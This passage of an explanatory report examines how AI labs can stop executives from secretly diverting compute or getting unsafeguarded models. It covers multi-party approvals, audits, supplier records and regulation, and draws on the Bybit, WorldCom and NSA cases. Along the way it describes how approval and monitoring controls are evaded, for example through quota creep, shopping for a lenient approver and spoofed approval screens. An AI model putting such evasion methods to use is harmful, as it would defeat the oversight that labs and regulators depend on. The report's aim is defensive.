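5. The scheduler calculates the hash again from the job it is about to start. If someone has changed the code or the number of chips since the approvers signed, the hashes differ and the job does not start.
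6. The software enters the request and every decision, including refusals, in the tamper-evident log. The approval expires at the end of the stated period.

The same rule has to cover changes to the scheduler and to the list of approvers. Otherwise one administrator could exempt an account, much as FTX's engineers exempted Alameda.

Raising a quota also needs approval, and any limit on unapproved increases should apply to their running total. Suppose managers may increase an allocation by up to 1% at a time without approval. Ten increases of 0.5% would turn 20,000 chips into 21,023, and the extra 1,023 would be enough for the hidden 90-day run.

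Access to a model without safeguards, meaning one that does not refuse harmful requests, should come with stricter terms. The approvers should know who will use it, for what purpose and for how long. The user should be able to send prompts to the model but should not receive the model file, since nobody can revoke a copy on a private server.

A lab can require several approvals to open a file by encrypting it and splitting the key among several custodians. A simple method hides the key as the height of a straight line at *x* = 0. If the key is 7, the lab could choose the line *y* = 7 + 3*x* and give three custodians the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line and find the key. One custodian alone learns nothing, because lines through a single point can have any height at *x* = 0. Real systems use much larger numbers and work with remainders. They should combine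 the points inside a tamper-resistant device so that nobody sees the key. Splitting the key protects the stored file but not copies already loaded on the cluster.

### Emergency access

Clusters also fail at night, when no approver may be awake, so engineers need a way to act alone in an emergency. The software can grant such access for, say, four hours, alert several people at once, and require a review by someone else the next day. At least one alert should go to someone the requester's managers do not control.

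Four hours on 1,000 chips comes to 4,000 chip-hours, so an executive would have to declare 540 such emergencies to complete the hidden 90-day run. Copying a model is much quicker. The research organisation RAND (2024) puts the size of frontier models' weights (their parameters) in the terabytes. At 10 gigabytes a second, a 2-terabyte file takes less than four minutes to copy. Emergency access for repairing the cluster should therefore not include permission to copy models.

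### Approvers as witnesses

Approvals help detect misuse as well as prevent it. An executive who can start a job alone may not have to explain it to anyone. If the job needs two approvals, at least two more people know that it exists, who asked for it and what the requester said it was for. The request is also a dated record of that stated purpose, which is evidence of deception if the requester lied.

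Someone who approved a bad request has a motive to keep quiet about it later, since exposure would reveal their carelessness, while someone who refused it has no such motive. The log should therefore keep refusals, and a reviewer should read them.

### The arithmetic of approval

Suppose a lab has 20 approvers, and each independently has a 5% chance of approving a bad request. If the requester can ask them in turn until one agrees, the formula used earlier for witnesses, 1 − 0.95^*n*, gives a 64% chance of success.

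If the software assigns one approver at random and that approver's decision is final, the chance is 5%. With two randomly assigned approvers, the chance is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%.

Taking the choice away from the requester matters more than adding an approver. If the job needs two approvals but the requester can look for them among all 20 people, the requester succeeds whenever at least two of the 20 are lenient. The chance of that is

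1 − 0.95^20 − 20 × 0.05 × 0.95^19 ≈ 26%,

about five times the risk with one randomly assigned approver. Random assignment also fails if the requester can withdraw a refused request and draw a new pair. After 20 attempts the chance of success rises from 0.25% to almost 5%. A refused request should therefore return to the same approvers.

A lab that records refusals can detect a requester who is looking for a lenient approver. A requester who needs one approval and asks the approvers on the list one by one would receive about 12 refusals on average. An alert after the second refusal would catch 90% of such attempts.

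All of this assumes that approvers decide independently, which is unlikely if they all fear the same boss. Let *p* be the chance that one approver gives way and *ρ* the correlation between two approvers' decisions, from 0 (independent) to 1 (always the same). The chance that both give way is

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

With *p* at 5% and *ρ* at 0.5, this is 2.6%, ten times the figure for independent approvers. With *ρ* at 1, it is 5%, so the second approver adds no protection.

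Fear would probably raise *p* as well. If the request comes from the chief executive, each subordinate might have, say, a 60% chance of approving it. Even if they decided independently, two of them would both approve 36% of the time. Replacing one of them with an outsider who has only a 5% chance of approving would cut this to 3%. Getting the same result with subordinates alone would require approval from seven of them.

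| Arrangement | Chance that a bad request succeeds |
|---|---|
| Requester needs one approval and can ask all 20 people | 64% |
| Requester needs two approvals and can ask all 20 people | 26% |
| One approver, assigned at random | 5% |
| Two approvers, assigned at random, deciding independently | 0.25% |
| The same two, with a correlation of 0.5 | 2.6% |
| Two subordinates who each approve 60% of the time | 36% |
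| One such subordinate and one outsider | 3% |

The 5% and 60% are assumptions, but a lab can measure the real rates by sending its approvers fake requests they should refuse. If they approved five out of 100, the true rate would probably be between 2% and 11%. Some of the fake requests should appear to come from an executive, because approvers may be more lenient with a boss than with a colleague.

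Some evidence suggests that intimidation helps people get away with fraud. Examiners in the 2026 survey reported bullying or intimidation by 11% of fraudsters. ACFE lists this behavior among the four warning signs associated with the longest-running frauds, along with an unwillingness to share duties. Frauds with each of these signs had median durations of 18 to 24 months, compared with 12 months for all frauds. Seniority may explain part of this, since executives have more power to bully people and their frauds last longer anyway.

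### How often fraudsters work together

Even approvers who are not afraid may be accomplices. Two or more people took part in 49% of the frauds in the same survey.

| Number of perpetrators | Share of cases | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 |

The 49% figure overstates how often colleagues jointly defeat a control, because some of the accomplices were outsiders. A supplier who pays a bribe, for example, cannot give the second approval on an internal request. Other employees made up 48% of accomplices, vendors 29% and customers 11%.

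A high share of collusion can be a sign that separated duties are working. Suppose 100 individuals and 20 groups attempt fraud. If a control stops 90 of the individuals and none of the groups, the number of frauds falls from 120 to 30, but the share involving collusion rises from 17% to 67%. The survey cannot show how many frauds by individuals the controls prevented.

Frauds with several perpetrators may cause larger losses because some large schemes need several people, so the larger losses do not prove that collusion makes fraud more profitable. A hidden training run is likely to be such a scheme, at least until AI agents can do all the work. ACFE found that more than half of the frauds involving non-cash assets, the category closest to compute, had multiple perpetrators. The figure for the technology industry was 54%.

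An executive who diverts compute may start with two or three loyal engineers. If those engineers are approvers and the executive can choose among the approvers, requiring two signatures won't stop the diversion. If the approval software picks approvers from other departments, the executive has to recruit or deceive someone new each time.

### What the approvers saw at Bybit

Honest approvers can also all make the same mistake if they rely on the same false information. On 21 February 2025, thieves took $1.46 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. The money was in a wallet that required at least three people to sign each transaction, according to NCC Group's *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*.

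The attackers got around the approval rule by changing what the approvers saw. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* describes the attack, drawing on an account by Andrew Fierman of the analysis company Chainalysis. The attackers first broke into the computer of a developer at the company that supplied the wallet software. They then altered the web page where Bybit's staff reviewed transactions so that it showed a routine transfer. The request the staff signed actually gave the attackers control of the wallet.

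Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, was the last to sign. CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* summarises the explanation he gave two hours after the theft, that every signer saw the same misleading display with the correct address. Fierman said that the signers approved the transaction without verifying its full details on the separate hardware device that held their keys. That check could have revealed the deception, but the procedure evidently did not make them do it.

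The shared web page pushed *ρ* in the earlier formula close to 1, so three signatures gave little more protection than one. A lab could have the same problem if an executive's staff control the page that approvers use. The page might describe a two-day evaluation on 1,000 chips while the scheduler receives a 90-day training job. Checking the hash in step 5 protects against this only if each approver's own device calculates the hash from the actual job and displays its main facts. At least one approver should also see the request through software that the requester's department does not maintain.

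### Two-person controls at the NSA

The US National Security Agency (NSA) adopted two-person controls after one of its contractors, Edward Snowden, copied about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents between August 2012 and May 2013. Nobody was to enter a data centre or machine room alone. This was one of 40 security measures the agency began in June 2013, which its director wanted finished within two years.

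The Department of Defense Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016) examined seven of the 40 measures. The agency had fully carried out two, only partly carried out the two-person rule and a rule requiring extra authentication for administrators, and failed to carry out the other three effectively. Auditors found unlocked server racks at three of the four sites they visited, including the agency's large data centre in Utah. The agency also did not supervise people closely enough once they were inside.

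A two-person entry rule loses much of its value if the racks are unlocked, because one person can open a rack while the other is looking elsewhere. A lab would have the same problem if it required two approvals for a training job but let dozens of engineers log in to the machines directly.

The NSA had also not known how many people had privileged access, which gives more control over its systems than ordinary users have. Staff said they had kept the list in a spreadsheet that they no longer had. The Department of Defense Inspector General found that the agency had reported some measures as complete when they were only partly done, and had in some cases written the supporting reports afterwards. The agency replied that it had acted quickly in an emergency and that its layered defences had greatly reduced the risk.

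In July 2019, six years after the programme began, Defense One (2019) reported that an inspector general had again found data centres and equipment rooms without proper two-person controls. The NSA had a strong motive to fix this and far more experience with secrecy than any AI lab. A lab's announcement that it has adopted two-person approval is therefore weak evidence that the rule works. A board should ask for a test in which somebody tries to start a large job alone.

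### Anthropic's rules and RAND's security levels

Anthropic says it requires two-party authorization for access to model weights. This is one of more than 100 security controls in the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections it introduced in May 2025, which also include stricter procedures for changing software.

If such a rule applied to executives, it would make it harder for an executive to fine-tune a copy of the lab's best model. It would not by itself stop an executive from training a small model from scratch, because that does not require the existing weights. It also might not stop hidden inference if the executive used an internal service that already had permission to run the model.

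Anthropic also limited which insiders its protections had to withstand. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, dated 14 May 2025, excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the scope of the security standard. The previous version had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. The new exclusion covered people who had persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who could request temporary access. Many senior technical staff would fit that description. The exclusion did not exempt them from the two-party rule, but the protections did not have to be strong enough to stop them.

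RAND's report, based on interviews with more than 30 experts, defines five levels of security for model weights. Insiders become a main concern at level 3.

| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Measures relevant to insiders | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Insiders and capable outside hacking groups | Fewer people with access to weights; an insider-threat programme; software that enforces security rules | 2 |
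| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Occasional tests of employees' integrity; vetting of investors and others with influence; a security team that can refuse to compromise | 4 |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervised physical access for everyone | 8 |

A security team that can refuse to compromise on security and supervised access with no exception for rank would both help against an executive who diverts compute. But RAND's report covers only the theft, copying or imitation of weights. A hidden training run that keeps its model on the lab's own cluster involves none of these, so a lab could reach RAND's security level 5 and still have no control over who launches jobs. RAND also judged in 2024 that no lab could yet reach level 5.

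Protection against theft can make diversion easier to hide. A later RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), extends the levels to the methods that labs use to improve their models. Its central principle is compartmentalisation, or restricting each person to the information their work requires. This limits what a spy can learn from one employee, but it also gives an executive a plausible reason to keep colleagues away from a project. A lab can reduce the conflict by telling approvers a project's purpose and chip-hours while withholding the technical details, provided that at least one approver may see everything.

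Forethought is more explicit about executives, recommending information security that is "robust against senior executives" to prevent them from giving models secret loyalties or gaining unauthorised access to versions without safeguards. It also proposes more sign-offs on uses that take a great deal of compute. Together, these measures come closer to what a lab needs than a two-person rule for weights does.

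*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers a hypothetical US government project to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive tasks. It proposes that Congress give a board of technical experts the power to approve or reject the training of new models and any expansion of what AI systems may do. Because the requirement would be law, the project's leader could not abolish it by changing an internal policy, whereas the people who wrote an approval rule at a private company can usually rewrite it.

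### The cost in speed

The time spent on approvals depends mainly on how many jobs need them. Suppose a lab runs 50,000 jobs in 90 days, and two approvers spend 15 minutes each on every job above the size limit. If 2% of jobs are that large, approvals take 500 hours, about what one full-time employee works in that period. Each of 20 approvers would handle roughly one request a day. If every job needed approval, the lab would need about 50 full-time employees, and each of the 20 approvers would face more than 50 requests a day and would probably start approving them without reading them.

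Delaying jobs until they are approved can cost more than the reviewers' time. If each of the 1,000 large jobs held 1,000 idle chips for four hours, the lab would lose 4 million chip-hours, worth $8 million at the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier. That is almost 2% of what a cluster of 100,000 chips can supply in 90 days. The scheduler can avoid most of this loss by running smaller jobs on the idle chips, but researchers would still have to wait for their results.

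A lab can shorten the wait by approving a series of related experiments in advance, with a fixed total of chip-hours and an expiry date. But the approvers would not see each job, so an executive could hide a false one among the real ones, and the lab would have to rely on random checks to catch it.

The stricter measures against theft raise similar objections. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed most about the measures at security levels 4 and 5 that would most harm productivity and collaboration. Some wanted to cut the number of people who can access weights to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect levels 4 and 5 to change how organisations work, for example by restricting researchers' travel and communication.

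Requiring two approvals for the largest jobs would be far less disruptive than that, but an executive who wanted to remove the requirement could still complain about delays, perhaps fairly. Raising the limit from 100,000 to 3 million chip-hours would spare many teams the wait, but it would also exempt the hidden 90-day run, which uses 2.16 million. Any increase in the limit should therefore need the agreement of someone who does not answer to the executive asking for it.

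## Audits and outside records that executives do not control

The internal auditors at WorldCom, an American telephone company, exposed the finance chief, Scott Sullivan, in June 2002, even though they answered partly to him. A committee of new directors then investigated. Its *Report of Investigation* (Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers, 2003) found that staff had made more than $9 billion of false or unsupported accounting entries since 1999, at the direction of a few senior executives. The committee could not interview Sullivan or the chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, so its account of who ordered what is incomplete.

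### How WorldCom's auditors found the entries

The auditors uncovered the part of the fraud that involved line costs, the fees WorldCom paid other companies to carry calls. These were running expenses, like rent, and should have reduced profit immediately. Sullivan had some of them recorded as capital spending, like the purchase of a building, so that WorldCom could spread the cost over many years. The company moved $3.85 billion over five quarters, between $610 million and $931 million each quarter, according to the *Revised Statement Pursuant to Section 21(a)(1)* that WorldCom sent to the SEC that July.

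Cynthia Cooper, the head of internal audit, had moved up a planned review of capital spending. On 29 May her team asked why several internal reports on that spending disagreed. One employee attributed part of the difference to "prepaid capacity", a term the auditors had apparently never heard, and said he did not understand it. Another also claimed to know little. Both knew far more than they admitted, and neither handed over the detailed schedules their groups kept.

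Gene Morse, a manager on Cooper's team, then got access to the computer system that held the accounting entries. He quickly found a false entry, because the false entries were very large and in round numbers. On 17 June Cooper and a colleague questioned an accountant who had made one of the entries. She sent them to her superiors, one of whom sent them to the controller, David Myers. Myers admitted that he had no support for the entries and said he would not create any.

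By then both executives had tried to delay or discourage the audit. Myers had emailed Cooper suggesting there was little to audit. On 11 June Sullivan asked her to wait until the third quarter and then look only at the second quarter's figures, because management planned to "clean up" some items first. WorldCom had already announced a write-down of $15 billion to $20 billion for the second quarter, so another $3.85 billion might have gone almost unnoticed.

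Cooper went instead to Max Bobbitt, who chaired the audit committee, the independent directors who oversaw the accounts. When Sullivan asked Bobbitt to give him the rest of the week to find a justification, Bobbitt refused and called a meeting for that afternoon. The board fired Sullivan on 25 June, 13 days after Cooper first contacted Bobbitt.

Cooper's access to the audit committee mattered, but the outcome also owed something to luck and timing. An audit of capital spending in 2001 had evidently missed the entries. In February 2002, Arthur Andersen, then the outside auditor, assured the committee that it had no disagreements with management and that the controls on line costs were effective. Ebbers resigned in April and KPMG replaced Andersen in May, so the people around Sullivan were changing when Cooper went to the committee.

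### What a compute auditor needs

WorldCom's auditors learned more by reading the accounting entries than by asking about them. A compute auditor should likewise be able to read the scheduler's records, the access lists and the suppliers' billing pages without asking the infrastructure team. The access should be read-only, so that nobody can accuse the auditor of altering the records. Executives should not be able to see which records the auditor has opened, because a search for one account would warn its owner.

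The auditor also has to report to someone other than the chief executive. This worked imperfectly even at WorldCom. On 13 June Bobbitt and KPMG's lead partner thought it premature to tell the full audit committee, which was meeting the next day, and the committee did not take up the matter until 20 June. The delay made little difference to a fraud that was already three years old, but an 88-hour burst of AI agents could start and finish within a week. A lab could avoid this delay by requiring that any suspicion about an executive go immediately to all the independent directors, before the auditor has proof.

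An executive who cannot stop an audit may still be able to cut its funding. In March 2002, about three months before the fraud was exposed, Ebbers recommended halving WorldCom's internal audit budget, according to committee minutes that the Los Angeles Times (2002) described. The minutes do not establish that he wanted to hide anything, since WorldCom was also cutting costs elsewhere. A lab's directors can prevent an executive from making such cuts, whatever the motive, by setting the audit budget themselves and reserving the power to hire, pay and dismiss the head of audit.

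Directors' independence does not help much if they cannot follow an executive's argument. Sullivan's justification seemed reasonable to some of WorldCom's directors who were not accountants, and some thought KPMG did not understand the industry. An executive explaining why a job needed 1,000 chips would have a similar advantage over directors who have never trained a model, so the board needs a technical adviser whom the executive did not choose.

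### A surprise audit, step by step

Cooper's audit came as a surprise only because she moved its date. A lab could plan for surprise from the start:

1. The chair of the audit committee picks the date by a random draw and tells nobody in management.
2. On arrival, the auditors freeze the records. They copy the job log, the approvals, the list of exempt accounts and the meter readings, suspend automatic deletion, and check the log against the fingerprints that outsiders hold. Jobs can keep running.
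3. They count chips at all sites on the same day, so that nobody can move servers from one building to another between visits. They work from the suppliers' delivery lists and include chips that the lab lists as idle, broken or in transit.
4. They draw chip-hours at random and look up the job that was using each one. They add every job from an exempt account, whatever its size, and repeat some of the jobs.
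5. They interview the owners of the chosen jobs separately, asking what each job was for, who wanted it and where the output went. They then ask the person who supposedly used the output. A genuine evaluation should have a reader.
6. They compare the results with invoices, power bills and shipping records that they have obtained directly from the companies that issued them.

The second step, preserving records, should not depend on the suspects. WorldCom's general counsel sent Sullivan and his staff a notice to preserve their records on 20 June, as soon as he learned of the problem. But Myers had begun discouraging the audit more than two weeks earlier, so there had already been plenty of time to destroy documents.

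Interviews limit how quickly auditors can work. Ten auditors doing five interviews each could cover 50 randomly drawn jobs on the first day, with about a 40% chance of including a run that takes 1% of the cluster's chip-hours. Covering the 300 jobs needed for a 95% chance would take six days, and by then everyone would know what the auditors were asking. The auditors should therefore begin with the jobs that look least like their descriptions and leave the routine ones for later in the week.

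How often should such audits happen? Suppose that they arrive at random, *r* times a year on average, so that having just had one tells an executive nothing about when to expect the next. The chance that at least one begins during a scheme that lasts *t* years is

1 − e^(−*rt*).

| Average number of audits a year | Chance that one begins during the 90-day run | Chance that one begins during the 88-hour burst |
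|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 1% |
| 4 | 63% | 4% |
| 12 | 95% | 11% |

If the lab instead held an audit every 91 days on known dates, an executive could fit the whole 90-day run between two audits.

These figures are for catching a scheme in progress, but an audit can also expose a finished one if the records survive. Even a lab that audits twice a year could find a burst of agents from months earlier in its logs. Surprise matters most for evidence that logs don't preserve: where the chips are, what is running on machines with no recorded job, and what people say before they have compared stories. In the survey of examiners, surprise audits were associated with much shorter frauds, though that correlation has the weaknesses described earlier.

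### Invoices, power bills and shipments

The last step of the audit relies on records kept by companies the executive does not run. How many such records exist depends largely on whether the lab rents or owns its compute.

| Lab | Main source of compute | Who else has records of its use |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave | The cloud companies |
| Anthropic | Mostly rented, from Amazon, Google and others | The cloud companies |
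| Google DeepMind | Google's own data centres | Google staff outside DeepMind |
| xAI | Data centres around Memphis that belong to its parent, SpaceX | Nobody independent of Elon Musk, apart from utilities and suppliers |

When a lab rents compute, its executives cannot edit the cloud company's records, so those records are an independent check on them. A lab that owns its data centres does not have this check. Google DeepMind's leaders do not run Google's data centres, so Google's records are a check on them, but not on Google's chief executive.

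A long-term contract may charge for chips even when they are idle, so the auditors need the usage data behind the invoices. The cloud company may hesitate to supply it, because the executive under suspicion represents a customer worth billions of dollars. The board should therefore ensure that the contract names the audit committee as the party with the right to request this data.

Financial auditors ask banks to confirm a company's balances and require the banks to reply to them directly. Compute auditors should likewise have suppliers confirm the lab's purchases directly. Jérôme Kerviel used forged emails to satisfy some of Société Générale's checkers, and an executive could similarly falsify an invoice that passes through their office. The auditors should also ask each cloud company for every account connected with the lab, since a list from the lab would omit a secret one.

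A power bill is less sensitive, because a large site's ordinary variation could hide the 1 megawatt that the 90-day run draws. That megawatt would stand out, however, at a building that the lab describes as empty or under construction. A burst of agents on 23,000 otherwise idle chips might add about 20 megawatts for four days, and a utility that records consumption every few minutes would capture the increase. But if the executive took the chips from other work, total consumption would hardly change.

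Owners can weaken this evidence by generating their own electricity. xAI has run gas turbines at its Memphis site, and auditors would have to estimate that power from gas purchases.

Suppliers sometimes notice discrepancies on their own. Two of WorldCom's network planners told investigators that sales staff from Nortel, an equipment maker, were disappointed not to be getting their fair share of WorldCom's capital spending, much of which existed only in the accounts. Nortel's staff had no reason to suspect fraud, and apparently nobody asked them. Redirected chips create the opposite discrepancy, because the supplier has delivered more than the lab can find. The audit committee could ask each chip supplier once a year for the quantities, serial numbers and delivery addresses of everything sold to the lab. Google designs its own chips, so its auditors would have to ask the companies that manufacture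 them.

### Chips held somewhere else

An executive could also use the lab's money to buy chips and keep them outside its data centres. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) simulates how a developer might evade regulation by splitting a training run among small sites with ordinary internet connections. Each site trains its own copy of the model, and the sites periodically exchange compressed updates and average them. The copies drift apart between exchanges, which wastes some compute.

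In the simulation, seven sites with 16 chips each were enough for about 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP of useful training, slightly more than the hidden 90-day run. The hardware would cost $6.3 million, but the training would take about two years. Finishing in 90 days would take more than eight times as many chips and cost over $50 million. Researchers have tried these methods with up to 16 copies of a model, but the simulated model is about ten times the size of those in the experiments behind the estimates, so the cost estimates could be quite wrong.

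The lab's scheduler and meters would not register such chips, but someone has to pay for them, so forensic accounting (searching financial records for evidence of wrongdoing) could reveal the purchase. Rahman suggests that a regulator could audit organisations it suspects of undisclosed compute purchases, and considers procurement on this scale easy to detect in a market economy. That is plausible for the largest runs the paper simulates, which need hundreds of millions or billions of dollars of hardware. It is doubtful for a $6.3 million purchase at a company like OpenAI, where that would be about 0.01% of annual compute spending.

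An auditor would do better to search by payee than by amount. The lab's payment ledger should list every company that sold it servers, rack space or cloud services, and each payment should match equipment in the inventory or capacity under the scheduler's control. The auditor would have reason to visit any address where the lab pays for electricity but lists no site, and any supplier in which an executive has a stake. If managers could approve purchases of up to $100,000 alone, an executive avoiding a second signature would need at least 63 invoices for the hardware, and the auditor could easily search for a run of bills just under the limit. A single false invoice for "consulting" would be harder to find, and the auditor would have to ask what the consultants produced.

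Small sites also need people to install and repair the machines, and Rahman points out that each of these workers might talk. The paper recommends a registry that would require owners to report when they acquire, transfer or scrap chips, along with inspections at short notice. The United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear facilities 18 times a year under an arrangement that lasted from 2011 to 2022. Evidence from one site could lead inspectors to the rest, but newer training methods can continue after a site is lost, so inspectors should visit all the suspected sites at the same time. A lab's board can give inspectors access to the lab's own facilities, but it would need the police or a regulator to get them into a private warehouse.

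### What boards are told

Even good records are of little use to directors if an executive decides which ones they see. In May 2002, WorldCom's staff prepared a board slide that split the year's planned capital spending of $4.9 billion into $2.4 billion for operations and $2.5 billion labelled "Corporate". The false entries were in the corporate half. Sullivan persuaded the chief operating officer to change the slide, and the board saw a version without the split. An AI lab's directors would have the same problem if their compute report had only one line for "research".

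Labs publish almost nothing about the compute figures their boards receive. Anthropic's directors may see a detailed breakdown or only a total, and outsiders cannot tell which. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as an example of what is too commercially sensitive to publish. That is a fair reason to withhold the figures from competitors, but not from directors.

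Helen Toner left OpenAI's board in November 2023, after it briefly removed the chief executive, Sam Altman. She said on *The TED AI Show* podcast in May 2024 that the board had learned from Twitter that OpenAI had released ChatGPT, and that Altman had not told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. Bret Taylor, who became chair after the dispute, replied that an outside law firm's review had found that the earlier board had not removed Altman out of concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. That finding does not contradict either of Toner's examples. Neither example concerned compute, but directors who could miss a public product launch could also miss a job on the company's own cluster.

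Hastings-Woodhouse, writing about the hypothetical government project, proposes reporting to the board at regular intervals, whenever compute grows by a set factor, and whenever a model shows a listed capability. Labs' own policies in 2025 used compute growth to trigger model testing. OpenAI set the threshold at a doubling of effective compute, which also counts improvements in methods, while Anthropic set it at four times and Google DeepMind at six. These triggers track a lab's strongest models. A hidden run on 1% of a cluster produces a weaker model, so it would set off none of them.

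To detect diversion, the board would need a report organised by project instead of by model. In two pages, it could list chip-hours used against chip-hours approved for each project, the unexplained total, accounts exempt from logging, and any changes to limits since the last report. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes sending reports of dangerous capabilities to the board, the internal auditors and a separate risk-monitoring team. A lab could send its compute report to the same readers.

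### What regulators receive

California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models. Summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. The staff who write the assessment can only cover uses they know about, so even an honest summary would omit a secret project. An executive who knew about the project would take a risk by letting the summary go out, because the law also forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the company would pay the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation, less than a quarter of the compute cost of the 90-day run.

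New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to take effect in January 2027. It requires developers to have safety frameworks and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Compute diversion that causes no safety incident would not trigger a report.

The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. They must also document how much compute went into training, and regulators can request the documentation. The hidden run is well below the 10^25 threshold. A US executive order in force from October 2023 to January 2025 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP and possession of very large clusters. The government could have learned from these reports how much compute a lab had, but not what the lab did with all of it.

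None of these laws requires a lab to break down its compute by use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), published by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, addresses the problem more directly. It proposes that labs set rules on who may use their most advanced internal systems and for what, and create a board to oversee internal deployment and a team to monitor it. Before using a new system internally, a lab would share a description of its capabilities and safeguards with selected staff and government agencies.

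| Law or proposal | What overseers receive | Compute broken down by use? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Summaries of risk assessments on internal use; incident reports | No |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Safety frameworks; incident reports | No |
| EU AI Act | Evaluations and documentation of covered models | Only the training compute of each model |
| Stix and colleagues' proposals | System descriptions before internal use; results of monitoring | No |

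Rules on internal use would help more with diversion than a risk summary, since an executive's private use of a model would break a stated rule even if it wasn't dangerous. But Apollo Research addressed its recommendations to companies, which can decline them. Regulators may already have more authority than they appear to. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts in the United States and the EU, and found that "deploy" could in most cases cover more than public or commercial release. Some of the definitions explicitly included internal use.

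Newer proposals could indirectly require a breakdown of compute use. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an outline for legislation published on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls for risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in each lab, and limits on the pace of development. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, would prefer a cap on the compute that labs use for AI research and development. To enforce such a cap, a regulator would need to know how much compute went to research and how much to serving customers, so it would have to demand accounts of roughly the kind that a board needs.

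### Anthropic's November promises as a test

The same essay contained two promises that depend on how Anthropic uses its compute. The company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, "by at least six weeks, from November to January", to improve its security and alignment. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) notes that Amodei might extend the delay if progress is unsatisfactory. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful.

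Nobody has produced evidence that Anthropic is breaking either promise. The promises make a good test because they are specific, recent and about internal use. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and was moving the same chips to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that someone would blow the whistle on a fake pause.

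Outside measurements could not settle this. A pretraining run the size of Grok 4's, spread over 90 days, would occupy about 160,000 chips. Six weeks without it would free around 160 million chip-hours, but Anthropic's other research and its customers could use them all, and its data centres would then draw about as much power as before. The next model's release date would not help much either, since companies delay releases for many reasons.

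Someone with access to the job records could check the first promise fairly easily. A frontier pretraining run occupies a large part of the fleet for weeks, and many engineers have to know about it. An auditor could list every job since November that used more than, say, 5,000 chips, read the code for each, and confirm the totals with Anthropic's cloud suppliers. The hardest part would be agreeing on definitions, because a large experiment to prepare for the next model can look a lot like the start of that model's pretraining.

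The 14-day wait is much harder to verify. The auditor would have to establish when the model became ready for use, read what people and agents asked it to do, and decide whether each task was capabilities research or safety research. Code that makes training more efficient could serve either. The wait lasts 336 hours, nearly four times as long as OpenAI's agents needed for the Navier–Stokes problem, so even a brief violation could matter. If a reviewer read 1,000 random sessions a day throughout the wait, and one in 10,000 sessions broke the rule, the chance of sampling at least one violation would be about 75%, but the reviewer would still have to recognise it.

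The 14-day wait is harder to verify than the delay to pretraining, but it may also be more valuable. Lifland estimates that the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because other research continues. If Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait as AI took over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. These estimates come from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty. If they are roughly right, a company would gain little by cheating on the pretraining delay and more by cheating on the 14-day wait.

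METR is the outside body best placed to look for diverted compute. Since October Anthropic has given a METR team what it calls employee-like access, and it says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess. This is far more access than regulators get. But it is not enough to detect an executive's secret project, because the project is secret from employees too. Evaluators would need an auditor's wider access, including to records that most staff cannot open.

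Auditors would also need to be free to report what they found. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could state their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, so readers can at least know what they are taking on trust. The public needs less detail about the November promises. METR could report whether Anthropic had kept each one, which records it had checked, and which it had requested but not received, without giving competitors useful information.
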